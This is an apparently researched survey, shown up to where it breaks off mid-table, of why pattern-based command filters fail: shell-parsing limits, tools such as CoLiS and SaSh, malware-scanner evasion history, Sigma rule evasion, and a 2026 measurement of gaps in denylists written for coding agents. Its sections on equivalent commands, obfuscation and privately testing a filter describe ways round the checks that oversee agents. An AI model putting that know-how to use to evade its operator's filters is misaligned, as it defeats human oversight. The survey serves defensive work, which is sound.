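A regular expression, in the strict mathematical sense, is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine reads the text once, character by character, and remembers only its current state. It can find a word or check a prefix, but it cannot follow nesting like that in `echo "$(echo $(date))"` to arbitrary depth, as Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017) point out in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*.

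A machine with a fixed number of states cannot check that every opening `$(` has a matching `)` at any depth of nesting. Suppose it has ten states. After reading eleven openings in a row, it must have been in the same state after two different numbers of openings, say three and seven. Three closings complete a text with three openings but leave four unclosed in a text with seven. The machine ends in the same state for both texts, so it either accepts both or rejects both. A machine with more states fails in the same way at a greater depth.

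A regular expression can handle nesting up to a depth that its author fixes in advance. Some programming languages add a recursion feature that handles nesting of any depth, although the result is no longer a regular expression in the strict sense.

A parser has a stack, a memory that grows when a nested construct opens and shrinks when it closes. It turns the text into a tree that records which words are program names, which are arguments and which commands sit inside others. In the shell, a word's role depends on its position. In `for i in a b; do echo $i; done`, the word `for` starts a loop, but in `ls for i in a b` it is the name of a file to list. `CC=gcc make` sets a variable for Make, while `make CC=cc` passes Make an argument. A parser also avoids the false alarm on `echo rm`, because the tree records `rm` as an argument to `echo`, which just prints it.

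Writing such a parser is laborious but feasible. Jeannerod and colleagues tested theirs on 31,521 POSIX shell scripts from Debian. It accepted 31,484 (99.88%) and took 12 milliseconds per script on average. They caution that accepting a script doesn't show that the resulting syntax tree is correct.

Even a correct tree describes only the command's structure, so it doesn't help with `make test`, whose effect depends on the makefile.

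### A line of Bash with two meanings

Some lines don't have a single correct tree. Andy Chu, who develops a Bash-like shell called OSH, gives a harmless example in Oils' *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016):

`array[X=b+2*3]=c`

Bash has indexed arrays, which store values at numbered positions, and associative arrays, which store them under names. In Chu's script, an `if` statement makes `array` an indexed array when the user starts the script with no arguments, and an associative array otherwise. The script then sets `b` to 1 and reaches the line above.

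| | Started without arguments | Started with an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of array | Indexed | Associative |
| How Bash reads the brackets | As arithmetic, 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 | As a piece of text |
| Where it stores `c` | At position 7 | Under the name `X=b+2*3` |
| Value of `X` afterwards | 7 | None |

If the array is indexed, the brackets contain an assignment, an addition and a multiplication, and the line also changes a second variable, whereas if the array is associative, the brackets contain a single string. The parser therefore can't build the syntax tree without the array's type, which depends on how somebody started the script.

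Chu then replaces the `if` statement's condition with an arbitrary program. Choosing the right parse tree now requires predicting that program's result. For the reasons behind Rice's theorem, no procedure can do this in every case. Parsing Bash is therefore undecidable, even without analysing what the commands do.

This ambiguity has little practical effect. Bash added associative arrays in version 4.0, most other shells don't have them, and POSIX doesn't include them, so the ambiguity cannot arise in a POSIX script. Chu calls it the only construct in Bash that a program cannot parse in advance, and proposes to fix it simply in OSH by requiring quotation marks around names in associative arrays. In Oils' *Blog Roadmap, and Project Roadmap* (2016), Chu presents the project as a working proof that parsing almost all shell and Bash code is decidable. A later Oils post mentions only a few real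 errors left to fix in parsing 130,000 lines of shell code from the Git project.

Jeannerod and colleagues show that POSIX has a similar problem. The `alias` command defines an abbreviation that the shell replaces before it splits a line into words. If a script defines `x` as `ls` when some program succeeds and as nothing when it fails, then a later line beginning `x for i in a b` either lists files or starts a loop. Unrestricted use of `alias` therefore makes even splitting a POSIX script into words undecidable. The problem disappears if scripts define aliases only outside `if` statements and other control structures. The Debian scripts used `alias` only twice, both times outside control structures.

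A checker can also handle Chu's example by building and examining both trees. That approach doesn't work for `eval`, whose argument could be any command. Jeannerod and colleagues found 42 uses of `eval` in 30 of the Debian scripts, about one script in a thousand.

### An exact definition of the shell

After a script has been parsed into a tree, an analyst needs an exact account of what each part does. The POSIX standard describes this in English, with 98 pages of core definitions. Greenberg and Blatt count 70 places relevant to the shell where it uses the word "unspecified" and 17 where it uses "undefined". Shells can differ at these points. For example, when a line opens a file and sets a variable without naming a program, POSIX lets the shell do either one first.

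Greenberg and Blatt turned the POSIX standard's prose description of the shell into a formal semantics called Smoosh, a set of mathematical rules for every small step the shell takes. Smoosh is also a working shell, so they could test the rules by running scripts. They compared it with seven other shells, including Bash, on three test suites. Smoosh followed the standard most closely on all three, and they found bugs in four of the other shells, in the standard and in its test suite.

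Smoosh leaves out locales, the settings that adapt a computer to a language and region. It also cannot read some common additions to POSIX, such as tests in double square brackets, and its handling of terminals is incomplete.

Smoosh's treatment of outside programs is the larger gap for anyone judging commands. In its normal mode, it runs them, as any shell would. It also has a mode that simulates the operating system and shows each step of a script without touching real files, but this mode follows only one path through the script and cannot run outside programs. It could show exactly how the shell turns `grep -c "$WORD" *.md` into a final list of arguments, but not what `grep` does with them.

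### Checking Debian's installation scripts

CoLiS, a French-led project, tried to predict the effects of whole scripts, including the programs they call. It studied Debian's maintainer scripts, which run when a user installs, updates or removes software. These scripts have full control of the computer, so a mistake in one can do serious damage.

*Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) describes the method used in CoLiS. A translator first rewrites each script in a simpler, exactly defined language. Symbolic execution then simulates the script with symbols in place of unknown facts, follows its branches and records the conditions that lead to each outcome. The simulator uses known values for the script's variables but treats the contents of the disk as unknown. For most of the standard programs that the scripts call, the team wrote formal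 descriptions of how the program changes the disk when it succeeds and what conditions can make it fail.

The `rancid-cgi` package has a script that removes an old settings file. In one result, the simulation showed that this script fails if a folder has the file's name, because the command it uses cannot remove folders. The package's maintainer confirmed the bug.

The team ran the tools on 28,814 scripts from 12,592 packages in about half an hour. The parser accepted every POSIX-compliant script, which was 99.9% of the total. The translator rejected 23% of the parsed scripts, mainly because they used wildcards, some special forms of variable or advanced redirections. The simulation covered 113,328 scenarios, such as installing a package or running one script twice. It fully completed 40% of them and partly completed another 12%.

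In 71% of the failures, a script used an outside program that the tools didn't support, or an unsupported feature of a supported program. Describing more programs would help, but there are many of them. In the 2017 collection, 693 scripts used a command that appeared in no other script, and about a quarter of all scripts used at least one command that appeared in 500 scripts or fewer.

The model also leaves out file permissions, timestamps and programs that run at the same time, and it limits how many times a loop can repeat. The team assumed that nothing else was changing the computer during an installation and that all the software a package depends on was present. They proved that the simulator covers every result the simplified script can reach within those limits, but they could only test the translation from the original shell script into the simplified one.

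Over several years the project reported 152 bugs, and Debian's developers had fixed 96 of them by the time of the paper. *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts* (2022) puts the share with fixes at more than two-thirds. Simple checks of the text found 95 of the bugs, such as scripts that lacked a required setting to stop at the first error. Symbolic execution found only five, partly because the simulation could not complete most scenarios. The results also show that simple textual checks can find many bugs when nobody is trying to evade them.

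These scripts are also unusually easy to analyse. Jeannerod and colleagues found that only one of 3,455 functions called itself, and that more than half of the `for` loops ran over lists written out in the script. Debian's rules specify which arguments each script can receive, whereas an agent's commands have no such rules.

### From patterns to simulated effects

ShellCheck is the most widely used tool for finding mistakes in shell scripts. It is a linter, a program that compares code with known bad patterns and prints warnings. About 65% of the top shell projects on GitHub use it, according to *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025).

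A 2015 accident illustrates the limits of analysing a script's text. An updater for the game service Steam worked out which folder it was in, saved the location in a variable and later deleted everything in that folder. If a user started the updater in a certain way, the first step failed and left the variable empty. The deletion then began at the top of the disk and removed every file the user was allowed to delete.

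Lazarek, Jung and colleagues wrote two attempted fixes that differ by one character. The first runs the deletion only if the location is not the top of the disk, which makes it safe. The second runs the deletion only if the location is the top of the disk, so whenever it runs, it targets the whole disk. ShellCheck did not recognise that the first is safe or that the second is certainly wrong, because its warning depends on the form of the deletion command and not on the condition around it.

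*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, 2026) presents SaSh, a system that simulates the script instead. SaSh is built around symbolic execution, but unlike CoLiS it also treats a script's inputs and environment variables as unknown. In the Steam updater, it splits the simulation at the step that can fail, into one branch where the variable holds a folder's location and another where it is empty. When the simulation reaches the deletion, hundreds of lines later, a program called a solver checks whether any branch could delete something critical. SaSh found the bug in the full updater in 4.8 seconds and gave no such warning about a corrected version.

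SaSh simplifies a great deal to keep the number of branches manageable. For each expansion, it tracks only how the result begins and ends and how many separate words it could become. It repeats most loops three times, doesn't model what files contain, and searches the branches that lead to destructive commands first. It handles `eval` only when the text to be run is already known, and it ignores `trap`, which sets commands to run when the script receives a signal, because a signal can arrive at any moment.

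The team tested both tools on 116 documented bugs in 61 real scripts. SaSh found 115 of them within a minute, including 97 within a second, and no longer gave the relevant warning on any corrected version. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42 of the bugs, 18 of them in a single script, even though the team counted any related warning as a success. It still gave seven of those warnings after the bugs had been fixed.

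The team then rewrote the scripts containing the 42 bugs that ShellCheck had caught, without changing the scripts' behaviour. ShellCheck found none of the bugs in the new versions, and SaSh found all 42. This shows that a pattern gives little protection against someone who knows it and can rephrase the script. It doesn't show how often an accidental change of wording would defeat ShellCheck, because the team made these versions to expose the weakness of matching syntax.

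SaSh's score probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar scripts, because the team chose the eight kinds of mistake it looks for by studying the same 61 scripts. SaSh also found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, which is better evidence that it works elsewhere. The team checked each bug by hand, and the projects had accepted 27 fixes when the paper was written. On a separate set of 119 correct scripts, SaSh finished analysing 110 within a minute, but three were still unfinished after an hour.

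The one bug SaSh missed was in a script that deletes a folder the user names. The user had asked the script only for a list of required software and didn't expect it to delete anything. The team could have made SaSh warn about such deletions, but in most scripts, deleting the folder the user names is intended. A filter for agents faces the same difficulty, because even a perfect prediction of an effect doesn't show whether the user wanted it.

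### Describing the outside programs

SaSh depends on specifications, which are short formal descriptions of what an outside program needs and what it changes. Experts wrote them by hand for a small set of programs. If SaSh has no specification for a program, it uses an empty one and continues as if the program had no relevant effect.

Caruca, a system by Lamprou and colleagues, produces specifications automatically. It first uses a language model to extract a program's options and the kinds of argument it accepts from the program's manual. Caruca then generates many combinations of options, arguments and files, runs the program on each one in an isolated environment, and records the program's requests to the operating system and changes to the disk. The language model is used only in the first step, so the specification is based on the program's observed behavior rather than the manual's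 description of it.

Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 programs that already had handwritten ones, and it found some conditions that the handwritten ones lacked. This takes a lot of computing, and the deletion program `rm` alone led to 8,749,056 combinations. In a larger set of 120 programs, Caruca produced partial specifications for 103 within an hour and for all but one within a day.

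Caruca normally tries at most four options at once. In a very large collection of scripts from GitHub, 99.998% of commands stayed within that limit. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, which can change how some programs behave. A Caruca specification therefore summarizes many tests, and a program could still do something different in a case that Caruca didn't try.

Researchers have also begun to describe the text that programs pass to one another. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues give the example of a script that runs `lsb_release -a`, which prints information about the installed version of Linux, and keeps only the lines that start with `desc`. The line it needs starts with `Description`, with a capital D, so the script keeps nothing. Given a regular expression for the lines that `lsb_release -a` can print, a checker can determine before the script runs that the filter will never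 match. Li, Lazarek and colleagues (2026), in *RT*, develop this idea into a system that checks chains of programs before they run. Regular expressions work here because many shell programs print lines of text without nesting.

When a script's text doesn't provide enough information, some checks can wait until the script is running. *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* (Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed to speed up scripts by running parts of them at the same time. Variables and nested commands made it hard to decide in advance which parts were suitable, so the system alternates between running a script and analysing what comes next. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues propose a monitor that stops a script just before a dangerous action if earlier analysis could not show that the script was safe.

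### Why success on ordinary scripts does not carry over

Current tools can almost always recover the structure of a script that a developer wrote in good faith and find many serious mistakes in it within a minute, as long as they have descriptions of the programs it calls. A command filter that used such tools would probably catch many of an agent's honest mistakes, such as deleting a folder whose name comes from an empty variable. This is an inference from scripts written by people, since none of these studies tested commands written by agents.

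Finding bugs is different from certifying that a script is harmless. SaSh assumes that a command succeeds unless the script explicitly handles its failure, and looks for problems that arise even when everything else goes well. Its makers chose this because almost any script can do damage in some strange environment, and a tool that considered every such environment would warn about nearly every deletion. This is reasonable for developers, who would soon ignore such a tool. But if SaSh gives no warning, that means only that it found none of the kinds of mistake it looks for, assuming favourable conditions.

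A filter that has to stop an adversary cannot make the same assumptions. The high percentages in this research are for what people normally write, and an adversary might choose something else. A filter that treated unknown programs as harmless would let through whatever they do. It could instead send every command it can't fully analyze to a reviewer, but the CoLiS results suggest there might be many of these. The CoLiS tools could not complete 60% of the scenarios, even though the scripts were regular and the team had studied them for years.

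Better specifications would reduce that number, but they cannot fully cover interpreters. A few lines can specify `head` completely, but a complete specification of `python3` would have to predict the behaviour of every Python program, which Turing and Rice proved impossible.

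## What happened when malware scanners relied on patterns

Antivirus companies have long had to judge programs whose authors want them to pass inspection, a problem that researchers studying shell scripts mostly avoid. These programs are malware, software written to do harm. Malware includes viruses, which copy themselves into other programs, and worms, which copy themselves across networks. Early scanners searched for fixed patterns, much as a denylist does, and malware authors soon learned to change whatever the patterns matched.

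### From fixed signatures to programs that change

A signature is a pattern that appears in a known piece of malware and, ideally, nowhere else. *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2003) gives the example of the Chernobyl virus, which peaked in 1998 and could overwrite a computer's hard disk. A scanner could recognise it by a sequence of 24 bytes. One signature caught three versions of the virus, which differed mainly in the date they did their damage.

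Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which encrypt most of their code with a new key each time they copy themselves. Only a short decryption routine stays unencrypted, and the virus varies that routine too. Metamorphic viruses rewrite all of their code with each copy, using different instructions that have the same effect.

Encryption works against scanners because computers store programs and data in the same form. An encrypted virus on disk looks like meaningless data to a scanner and becomes code only when the program decrypts and runs it. Programs that unpack themselves hide their code the same way. A shell command can also contain or fetch text that is only data when a filter reads it but that an interpreter can later run as a program.

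Scanner makers responded with emulation. The scanner runs a suspicious program in a simulated computer and repeatedly searches the simulated memory for signatures. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, so its original code eventually appears in that memory, where the same signatures as before can match it. Emulation helps less against a metamorphic virus, which has no constant code for a signature to match.

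Modern antivirus products combine many methods. Karsten Hahn, a malware analyst at the German antivirus company G DATA, points out in *The real reason why malware detection is hard—and underestimated* (2022) that a 2005 textbook already described emulation, memory scanning and tools that block suspicious behaviour. Classifiers that learn from examples came later, and G DATA's own dates from 2018. A method that detects only 20% of malware can still be worth adding if it catches samples that the others miss. Hahn accepts Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect, but notes that the proof does not rule out a detector that is right 99.9999% of the time.

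False alarms are harder to manage, because when one layer raises a false alarm, the whole product usually does too. For a 2014 thesis, Hahn built a detector that looked for oddities in the structure of program files, and tested it on about 50,000 clean files and 103,000 malicious ones. One setting caught 98.47% of the malware but also flagged 8.81% of the clean files. Reducing false alarms to 0.17% cut the detection rate to 37.80%. Even at 0.17%, the detector would flag about 850 of the roughly 500,000 files in a typical Windows system folder, which is far too many for a product that removes files automatically. Hahn puts the tolerable rate below 0.001%, or fewer than five of those files.

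Watching a program's behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, renames many files at once and makes their contents look random. Backup programs also do both when they compress the files they save, so the difference is whether the user wanted the changes.

### Tests with altered viruses

Christodorescu and Jha tested whether scanners that rely on signatures could still detect a virus after its code was altered. They took four viruses that three commercial scanners, Norton, McAfee and Command, all detected. They then inserted instructions that do nothing and rearranged the code in the file without changing the order in which it runs. None of the scanners detected any of the altered viruses.

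The researchers' own tool, SAFE, first works out the order in which a program's instructions can run and marks those that have no effect. It then searches for a pattern that allows for such instructions and for different choices of storage location. This resembles canonicalisation, because many spellings of a virus match one description. SAFE detected all ten versions of each virus and raised no false alarm on four harmless programs, though four are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate. It was also slow, taking about 16 minutes to check Apple's QuickTime player against a single virus, not counting the time other software needed to prepare the program for analysis.

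*Testing Malware Detectors* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2004) reports a later, larger test on eight viruses written in Visual Basic. These viruses are more like shell commands than Chernobyl is, because an interpreter runs them from readable text. The researchers generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus and scanned them with Norton, McAfee and Sophos. The scanners did fairly well against renamed variables and inserted junk, but much worse against reordered or encoded code. Results also varied greatly by virus, with McAfee missing 5% of the Melissa variants and 75% of the Anna Kournikova variants.

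The length of the signature explains part of this variation. For three of the viruses, Sophos appeared to use the whole text as the signature, and it missed every variant. Norton's signature for Anna Kournikova covered 3% of the virus's text, and Norton missed only 12% of the variants. But another short signature, which covered 6% of a different virus, missed 85% of its variants.

A long signature is unlikely to match a harmless program by chance, but it fails to match the virus after almost any change. A short or common pattern causes false alarms, although long ones can too. While Christodorescu and Jha were writing their paper, a virus scanner quarantined the harmless draft because it contained a table of the signatures they had found. People who write deny rules face the same choice between matching an exact command and matching a single word, which can also block harmless commands such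 as `echo rm`.

The researchers had worked out those signatures without access to the scanners' lists, by observing which files each scanner flagged. A secret list therefore gives limited protection against someone who can submit many inputs and see the verdicts.

### Describing behaviour instead of bytes

SAFE still described a virus by its particular instructions. In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues tried to describe what those instructions accomplish. Their detector returns either "yes" or "don't know".

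"Semantics-Aware Malware Detection" describes a detector that compares programs with templates, which are short abstract programs with placeholders for storage locations and constants. One template describes a loop that reads data from one area of memory, transforms it and writes it to another, followed by a jump into the result. Many worms unpack themselves this way. Another template describes writing and sending mass email.

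Under the paper's definition, a program satisfies a template if it contains a sequence of instructions that can have the same effect. More exactly, there must be some starting state and some choice of values for the placeholders for which three conditions hold:

- Every memory location that the template changes ends up with the same value under the program's instructions.
- The program makes the template's requests to the operating system, in the same order and with the same arguments and results. It may make other requests in between.
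- If the template ends by jumping into memory that it has changed, the program does so too.

No procedure can decide for every program whether it satisfies a template, so the researchers' tool checks a stricter condition. Each instruction in the template must have a counterpart in the program, and any code in between must preserve the values that pass from one instruction to the next. The tool tries faster checks first and uses automatic theorem provers for harder cases. If it reports a match, the program does satisfy the template.

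The team tested 21 email worms, seven from each of three families: Netsky, Beagle and Sober. They left three Netsky worms out of the score because the software that translates machine code into readable instructions failed on them. The unpacking template matched every worm the tool could analyse. The email template matched the remaining Netsky worms and, after small adjustments, the Beagle worms, but it matched none of the Sober worms because the tool couldn't follow their calls to a Visual Basic library. McAfee used 13 signatures for the same 21 worms.

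On a set of 2,000 harmless programs, the tool raised no false alarms among those it could translate, though it took almost three minutes per program on average. The team also made 20 variants of one Beagle worm with each of three kinds of added code. The detection rates were:

| Added code | Template detector | McAfee |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that do nothing | 100% | 75% |
| Operations that store and retrieve values | 100% | 25% |
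| Arithmetic | 95% | 5% |

The single miss was a variant that replaced an instruction in the template with an equivalent sequence. The paper illustrates a related limit with a harmless example, a template that sets ten memory cells to zero in order. A program that clears the even-numbered cells and then the odd-numbered ones has the same final effect, but the tool returns "don't know" because the order differs. Describing behaviour covers many more variants than describing bytes, but a description detailed enough for a tool to check can still miss equivalent programs.

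Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and Jha later proved that the template detector is complete for several common kinds of obfuscation, meaning that it recognises malware however an author applies them. The proof does not cover other kinds of obfuscation.

### An adversary who studies the detector

These detectors did well against disguises that virus writers already used. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda asked whether the detectors would still work against an attacker who knew how they worked.

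Static analysis of a program depends on fixed values in its code, such as the location of the next instruction or the address of a variable. Moser and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a compiled program so that it calculates these values as it runs, in ways that are hard to predict from the code. Static analysis can then no longer determine which instructions follow one another or which data they use.

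The team applied the tool to three worms (two versions of MyDoom and one of Klez) and confirmed that the rewritten worms still worked. Four commercial scanners had detected all three originals. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all of the rewritten worms, while McAfee and AntiVir each missed one. The remaining detections depended at least partly on data that the tool had left unchanged in the files.

The more important test was of a research detector that used model checking to look for programs that copy their own file to another location. It recognised all three original worms and none of the rewritten ones. Moser and colleagues did not run the 2005 template detector but argued that it would fail for similar reasons.

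This kind of evasion is useful only if the rewritten programs still work, and most of them did. The team rewrote 93 standard Linux tools from the GNU collection that includes `cat` and `head`, and the rewritten tools passed all 210 of the collection's tests. Of 774 programs from a Linux computer, 11 crashed after rewriting. The simpler version of the method more than tripled the size of the code on average, and programs that did heavy computation took about 50% longer to run. Neither the added size nor the slowdown would discourage many malware authors.

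A stronger version of the method hides a value behind a satisfiability problem, the kind used in the proofs by Spinellis and by Bueno and colleagues. Working out the exact value from the code is then NP-hard. A scanner doesn't always need the exact value, because it could treat the program as unknown and refuse it. Moser and colleagues considered flagging programs that show signs of obfuscation, but warned that this would cause false alarms because honest companies also obscure their code to protect trade secrets.

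They preferred to observe running programs, because most of these disguises stop working once the code executes. They also noted that nobody had yet found their techniques in real malware. Their results therefore show how an adversary could evade static detectors, but not how often those detectors were failing in 2007.

### Disguised commands in PowerShell

Attackers and defenders later repeated this contest over command lines. PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell and scripting language, is already on most Windows computers, so an attacker can use it without installing anything. Bohannon and Holmes reported in *Revoke-Obfuscation* (2017) that most efforts to detect its misuse applied simple text matches and regular expressions to logs. They explained that this approach is fragile because a PowerShell command can have several names, parts of a name can be optional, and a script can assemble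 a name from pieces while it runs. Tools could already produce such variants automatically, and investigators had found the tools' output in real malware.

Detection depends heavily on where a defender reads the code. Windows can record the command line that starts PowerShell, but that line may not contain the script. PowerShell can also record each block of code it runs, including code the script has just generated. This second log automatically captures most disguised code in its undisguised form, for the same reason that emulation exposed polymorphic viruses. The abstract for *Revoke-Obfuscation*, a 2017 DEF CON talk on the same work, says that command-line signatures will "work sometimes" and that scanning at run time is significantly better, but warns that obfuscation can defeat both.

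In 2019, Li, Chen and colleagues tried to remove a script's obfuscation before checking it. Their system parses the script into a tree, finds the branches that look obfuscated, runs them in an emulator and replaces them with the recovered text. A conventional detector can then scan the result. This canonicalisation requires running parts of the script, which a pattern rule cannot do.

Bohannon and Holmes also used obfuscation itself as evidence. Heavily obfuscated code looks very different from code people normally write, so a detector can flag it for investigation. In a small experiment they describe, the four most common letters made up 24% of a script with randomly generated names, compared with at least 35% of ordinary scripts. Their system combines statistical measures of this kind.

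Unlike a list of known attacks, this approach can detect a disguise that nobody has seen before. But it detects only disguise, so it doesn't flag an unlisted equivalent command with ordinary spelling, such as `head notes.txt`.

### How many command-line rules people could evade

Large organisations collect activity logs from their computers in a central system and search those logs for signs of an attack. Many use Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that volunteers maintain. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) reported how easily an attacker could avoid these rules.

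The researchers examined all 292 Sigma rules that dealt with newly started Windows programs in a February 2021 copy of the collection, or 41% of its rules. Most of these rules' search terms concerned the command line or the program's name. For each rule, the researchers tried to reproduce the suspicious command on a Windows 10 computer and confirm that the rule matched it. They then looked for another command line that did exactly the same thing without matching that rule or triggering any new one.

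| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evaded | 19 | 7% |
| Evasion possible but unconfirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Rule faulty, so excluded | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

The researchers evaded at least part of 129 rules, or 44%. This is a minimum, because they looked only for straightforward changes and often couldn't obtain the software needed to test the unconfirmed cases. They added characters that a program ignores, left out unnecessary ones, reordered arguments, or replaced an option or value with an equivalent. For instance, `head -n 5 notes.txt` and `head --lines=5 notes.txt` both print five lines.

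Sigma rules also have an advantage over most command filters, because they match against the command line that the operating system records when a program starts, which is after the shell has expanded it.

Uetz and colleagues found no reliable data on how often real attackers evade these rules, so the study doesn't show that attackers escape 44% of the time. An attack usually involves several steps, and an attacker who evades one rule might trigger another. The researchers don't think better rules would solve the problem, because no rule writer can anticipate every variation.

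One remedy, AMIDES, keeps the detection rules and adds a learned classifier. It splits each command line into words, gives more weight to rare ones, and checks whether the command is more similar to the terms in the rules or to harmless commands from the same organisation. The rules serve as its examples of malicious behaviour, so it doesn't need a large set of real attacks. With each alert, it lists the rules that the command most resembles.

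The team trained AMIDES on two weeks of records from an organisation with more than 50,000 users, then tested it on the next two weeks of records and 512 evasions they had written. AMIDES caught 358 of the evasions (70%) and raised no false alerts on 74.4 million harmless events. For 95% of the evasions it caught, the correct rule was among its top ten suggestions.

A slightly more sensitive setting caught 75%, but only about one alert in ten was real. That works out to roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks, or only about 0.005% of the harmless events.

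The lack of false alerts may be hard to reproduce elsewhere because all the harmless events came from computers that ran a remote-controlled browser and related applications. The four weeks of records contained only 266 different program names, and a coding agent's commands probably vary more. Detection also fell significantly when the researchers left some evasions in the supposedly harmless training data, as might happen in an organisation that had missed earlier attacks.

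AMIDES detects a command only if it still resembles a rule, so it is better at catching a respelled option than a different program with the same effect. *Catch Me If You Can* addresses the latter, harder case, and the 2026 paper describes an automated way to test whether rules detect an attacker's intent or only surface patterns. An attacker might also design commands that AMIDES would misclassify. Uetz and colleagues think this would be difficult in practice, because the attacker has only one chance to avoid detection, but they did not test it.

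Despite these results, the researchers defend rules. In their 2024 conference slides, they describe rules as the primary means of detecting threats, with more true alerts and fewer false ones than systems that flag anything unusual. An analyst can read a rule, see why it matched and adjust it. Much of the team works at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. In its article *AMIDES detects new varieties of cyberattacks*, Uetz calls signatures "the most important way to detect cyberattacks in enterprise networks", but adds that they are not a complete solution.

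### How far the comparison with agents goes

Command filters share the weakness that ran through this history, but the comparison has limits, some of which favour the people who run agents.

An antivirus product has to accept software in whatever form developers supply it, including packed programs, but an agent's operator can restrict the language the agent uses for commands. Allowing only commands made of plain words would prevent many disguises, though the agent could still use unlisted commands that have the same effect or run programs stored in files.

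False alarms also do less harm in a command filter than in a malware scanner. If a scanner wrongly removes a system file, the computer may stop working, which is why Hahn's limit on false alarms is so strict. If a filter wrongly refuses a command, the agent can often write a plainer one that does the same job. A higher rate of false alarms is therefore acceptable in a command filter, as long as its refusals don't all become questions for the user.

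Obfuscation may also be a stronger warning sign in an agent's commands, because an agent has no trade secrets to protect from its own operator. But an agent may still encode text for innocent reasons, such as passing text full of quotation marks to another program. The studies of PowerShell and Windows rules did not measure how often agents do this, so they give no false-positive rate for a check that flags obfuscated commands.

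Other differences favour the attacker. A worm has to spread, so a signature made from its first known copy can protect many later victims. An agent's harmful command may refer to one project's files and never occur again, which gives a filter's maker less to learn from. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent may also be able to install the same product and test many commands against its filter in private before taking the one chance that Uetz and colleagues describe.

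## A measurement of 1,709 denylists written for AI agents

An attacker who can test commands in private needs only one gap in a filter's rules. In June 2026, Chen and Lin reported on such gaps in 1,709 denylists that developers had written for coding agents, collected from public projects on GitHub. They searched for unlisted equivalents, like `head` when a list names only `cat`, and sorted the effects that the lists are meant to prevent into seven file operations. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to prevent it omitted at least one command that performs it.

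### What counts as a gap

A denylist contains patterns but no statement of purpose. A developer may block `cat notes.txt` to keep the file private, or only because they want the agent to read files with a different tool. Chen and Lin had to decide what a list was for before they could judge whether it was complete.

Chen and Lin describe purposes as seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. Moving a file isn't a separate operation because it amounts to a copy followed by a deletion. Running code isn't one either, because it has no single effect that a test could look for. Chen and Lin treat a rule meant to stop code from running as a rule against the file changes that the code can make.

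Each operation applies to particular files, so "read `notes.txt`" and "read `plan.txt`" are different operations. A placeholder can stand for any name, so one operation can cover every file that ends in `.md`, for example.

The definitions concern a list *L*, an operation *o* and the commands on one computer. Let *P*(*c*, *a*, *o*) mean that command *c* with arguments *a* performs *o*, and let *L*(*c*, *a*) mean that some rule on the list matches *c* with *a*.

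| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| *L* blocks *o* | *P*(*c*, *a*, *o*) and *L*(*c*, *a*) are both true for at least one *c* and *a* |
| *L* fully blocks *o* | *L* blocks *o*, and *L*(*c*, *a*) is true whenever *P*(*c*, *a*, *o*) is true |
| *L* incompletely blocks *o* | *L* blocks *o*, but for at least one *c* and *a*, *P*(*c*, *a*, *o*) is true and *L*(*c*, *a*) is false |

A list whose only rule is `cat notes.txt` doesn't fully block reading `notes.txt`, because it misses `head notes.txt`. The list has no gap for `README.md`, since none of its rules protect that file and its author presumably didn't want them to. An unlisted command is equivalent to a listed one if it performs the same operation, even if the two are otherwise different and no bug is involved.

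The paper's formula for "fully blocks" contains a stray negation. As printed, it requires the list to match none of the commands that perform the operation, which contradicts the condition that the list block at least one of them. The sentence after the formula gives the correct meaning, and the results depend on the formula for "incompletely blocks", which is correct.

Chen and Lin infer each list's purpose from two assumptions. The first is that an author who wants to prevent an operation will list at least one command that performs it. The second is that authors keep their lists short, because a long list gets in the way of normal development, so a listed command is probably there for a reason. Chen and Lin concede that finding out precisely what the list authors wanted would take in-depth interviews.

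### Testing commands by their effects

The paper calls the system that searched for gaps ShellSieve in its abstract and CmdNeedle everywhere else. The system analyses the commands in the deny rules and the programs on a test computer in the same way, so that it can compare what the rules stop with what the remaining programs can do.

A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reads each command's help text, manual pages and, if there is one, its entry in a public catalogue of misused programs. The model then proposes operations that the command could perform and the arguments that would trigger them. The command must perform the operation without a chain of other commands. If the command comes from a deny rule, the rule must also match the proposed arguments, because otherwise the list doesn't stop that operation.

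Language models make mistakes about commands, so ShellSieve runs each command they propose in a sandbox and checks the result. To test whether a command reads a file, it puts a random marker in a new file, runs the command on that file and looks for the marker in the output. `cat` passes this test because it prints the marker. For copying, ShellSieve checks that the destination exists and has the same content as the original. The checks ignore warnings and error codes because a command can print a private file and then report an error.

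If a proposal fails, the model receives the error message and can revise the arguments up to five times. Chen and Lin decided against using a second language model to judge the proposals, because it could make the same mistakes as the first. The final step is to check each list for gaps. A list has a gap if it blocks an operation but omits a command that performs it.

The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25, so either a developer or an attacker could probably afford to check a list this way.

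### How many lists had gaps

Chen and Lin found lists for Claude Code in 24,453 GitHub repositories (project folders), for OpenCode in 1,253 and for Codex in 142. To save time, they randomly sampled 1,000 of those for Claude Code. The final data set has 13,332 rules, about eight per list.

| Stars | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
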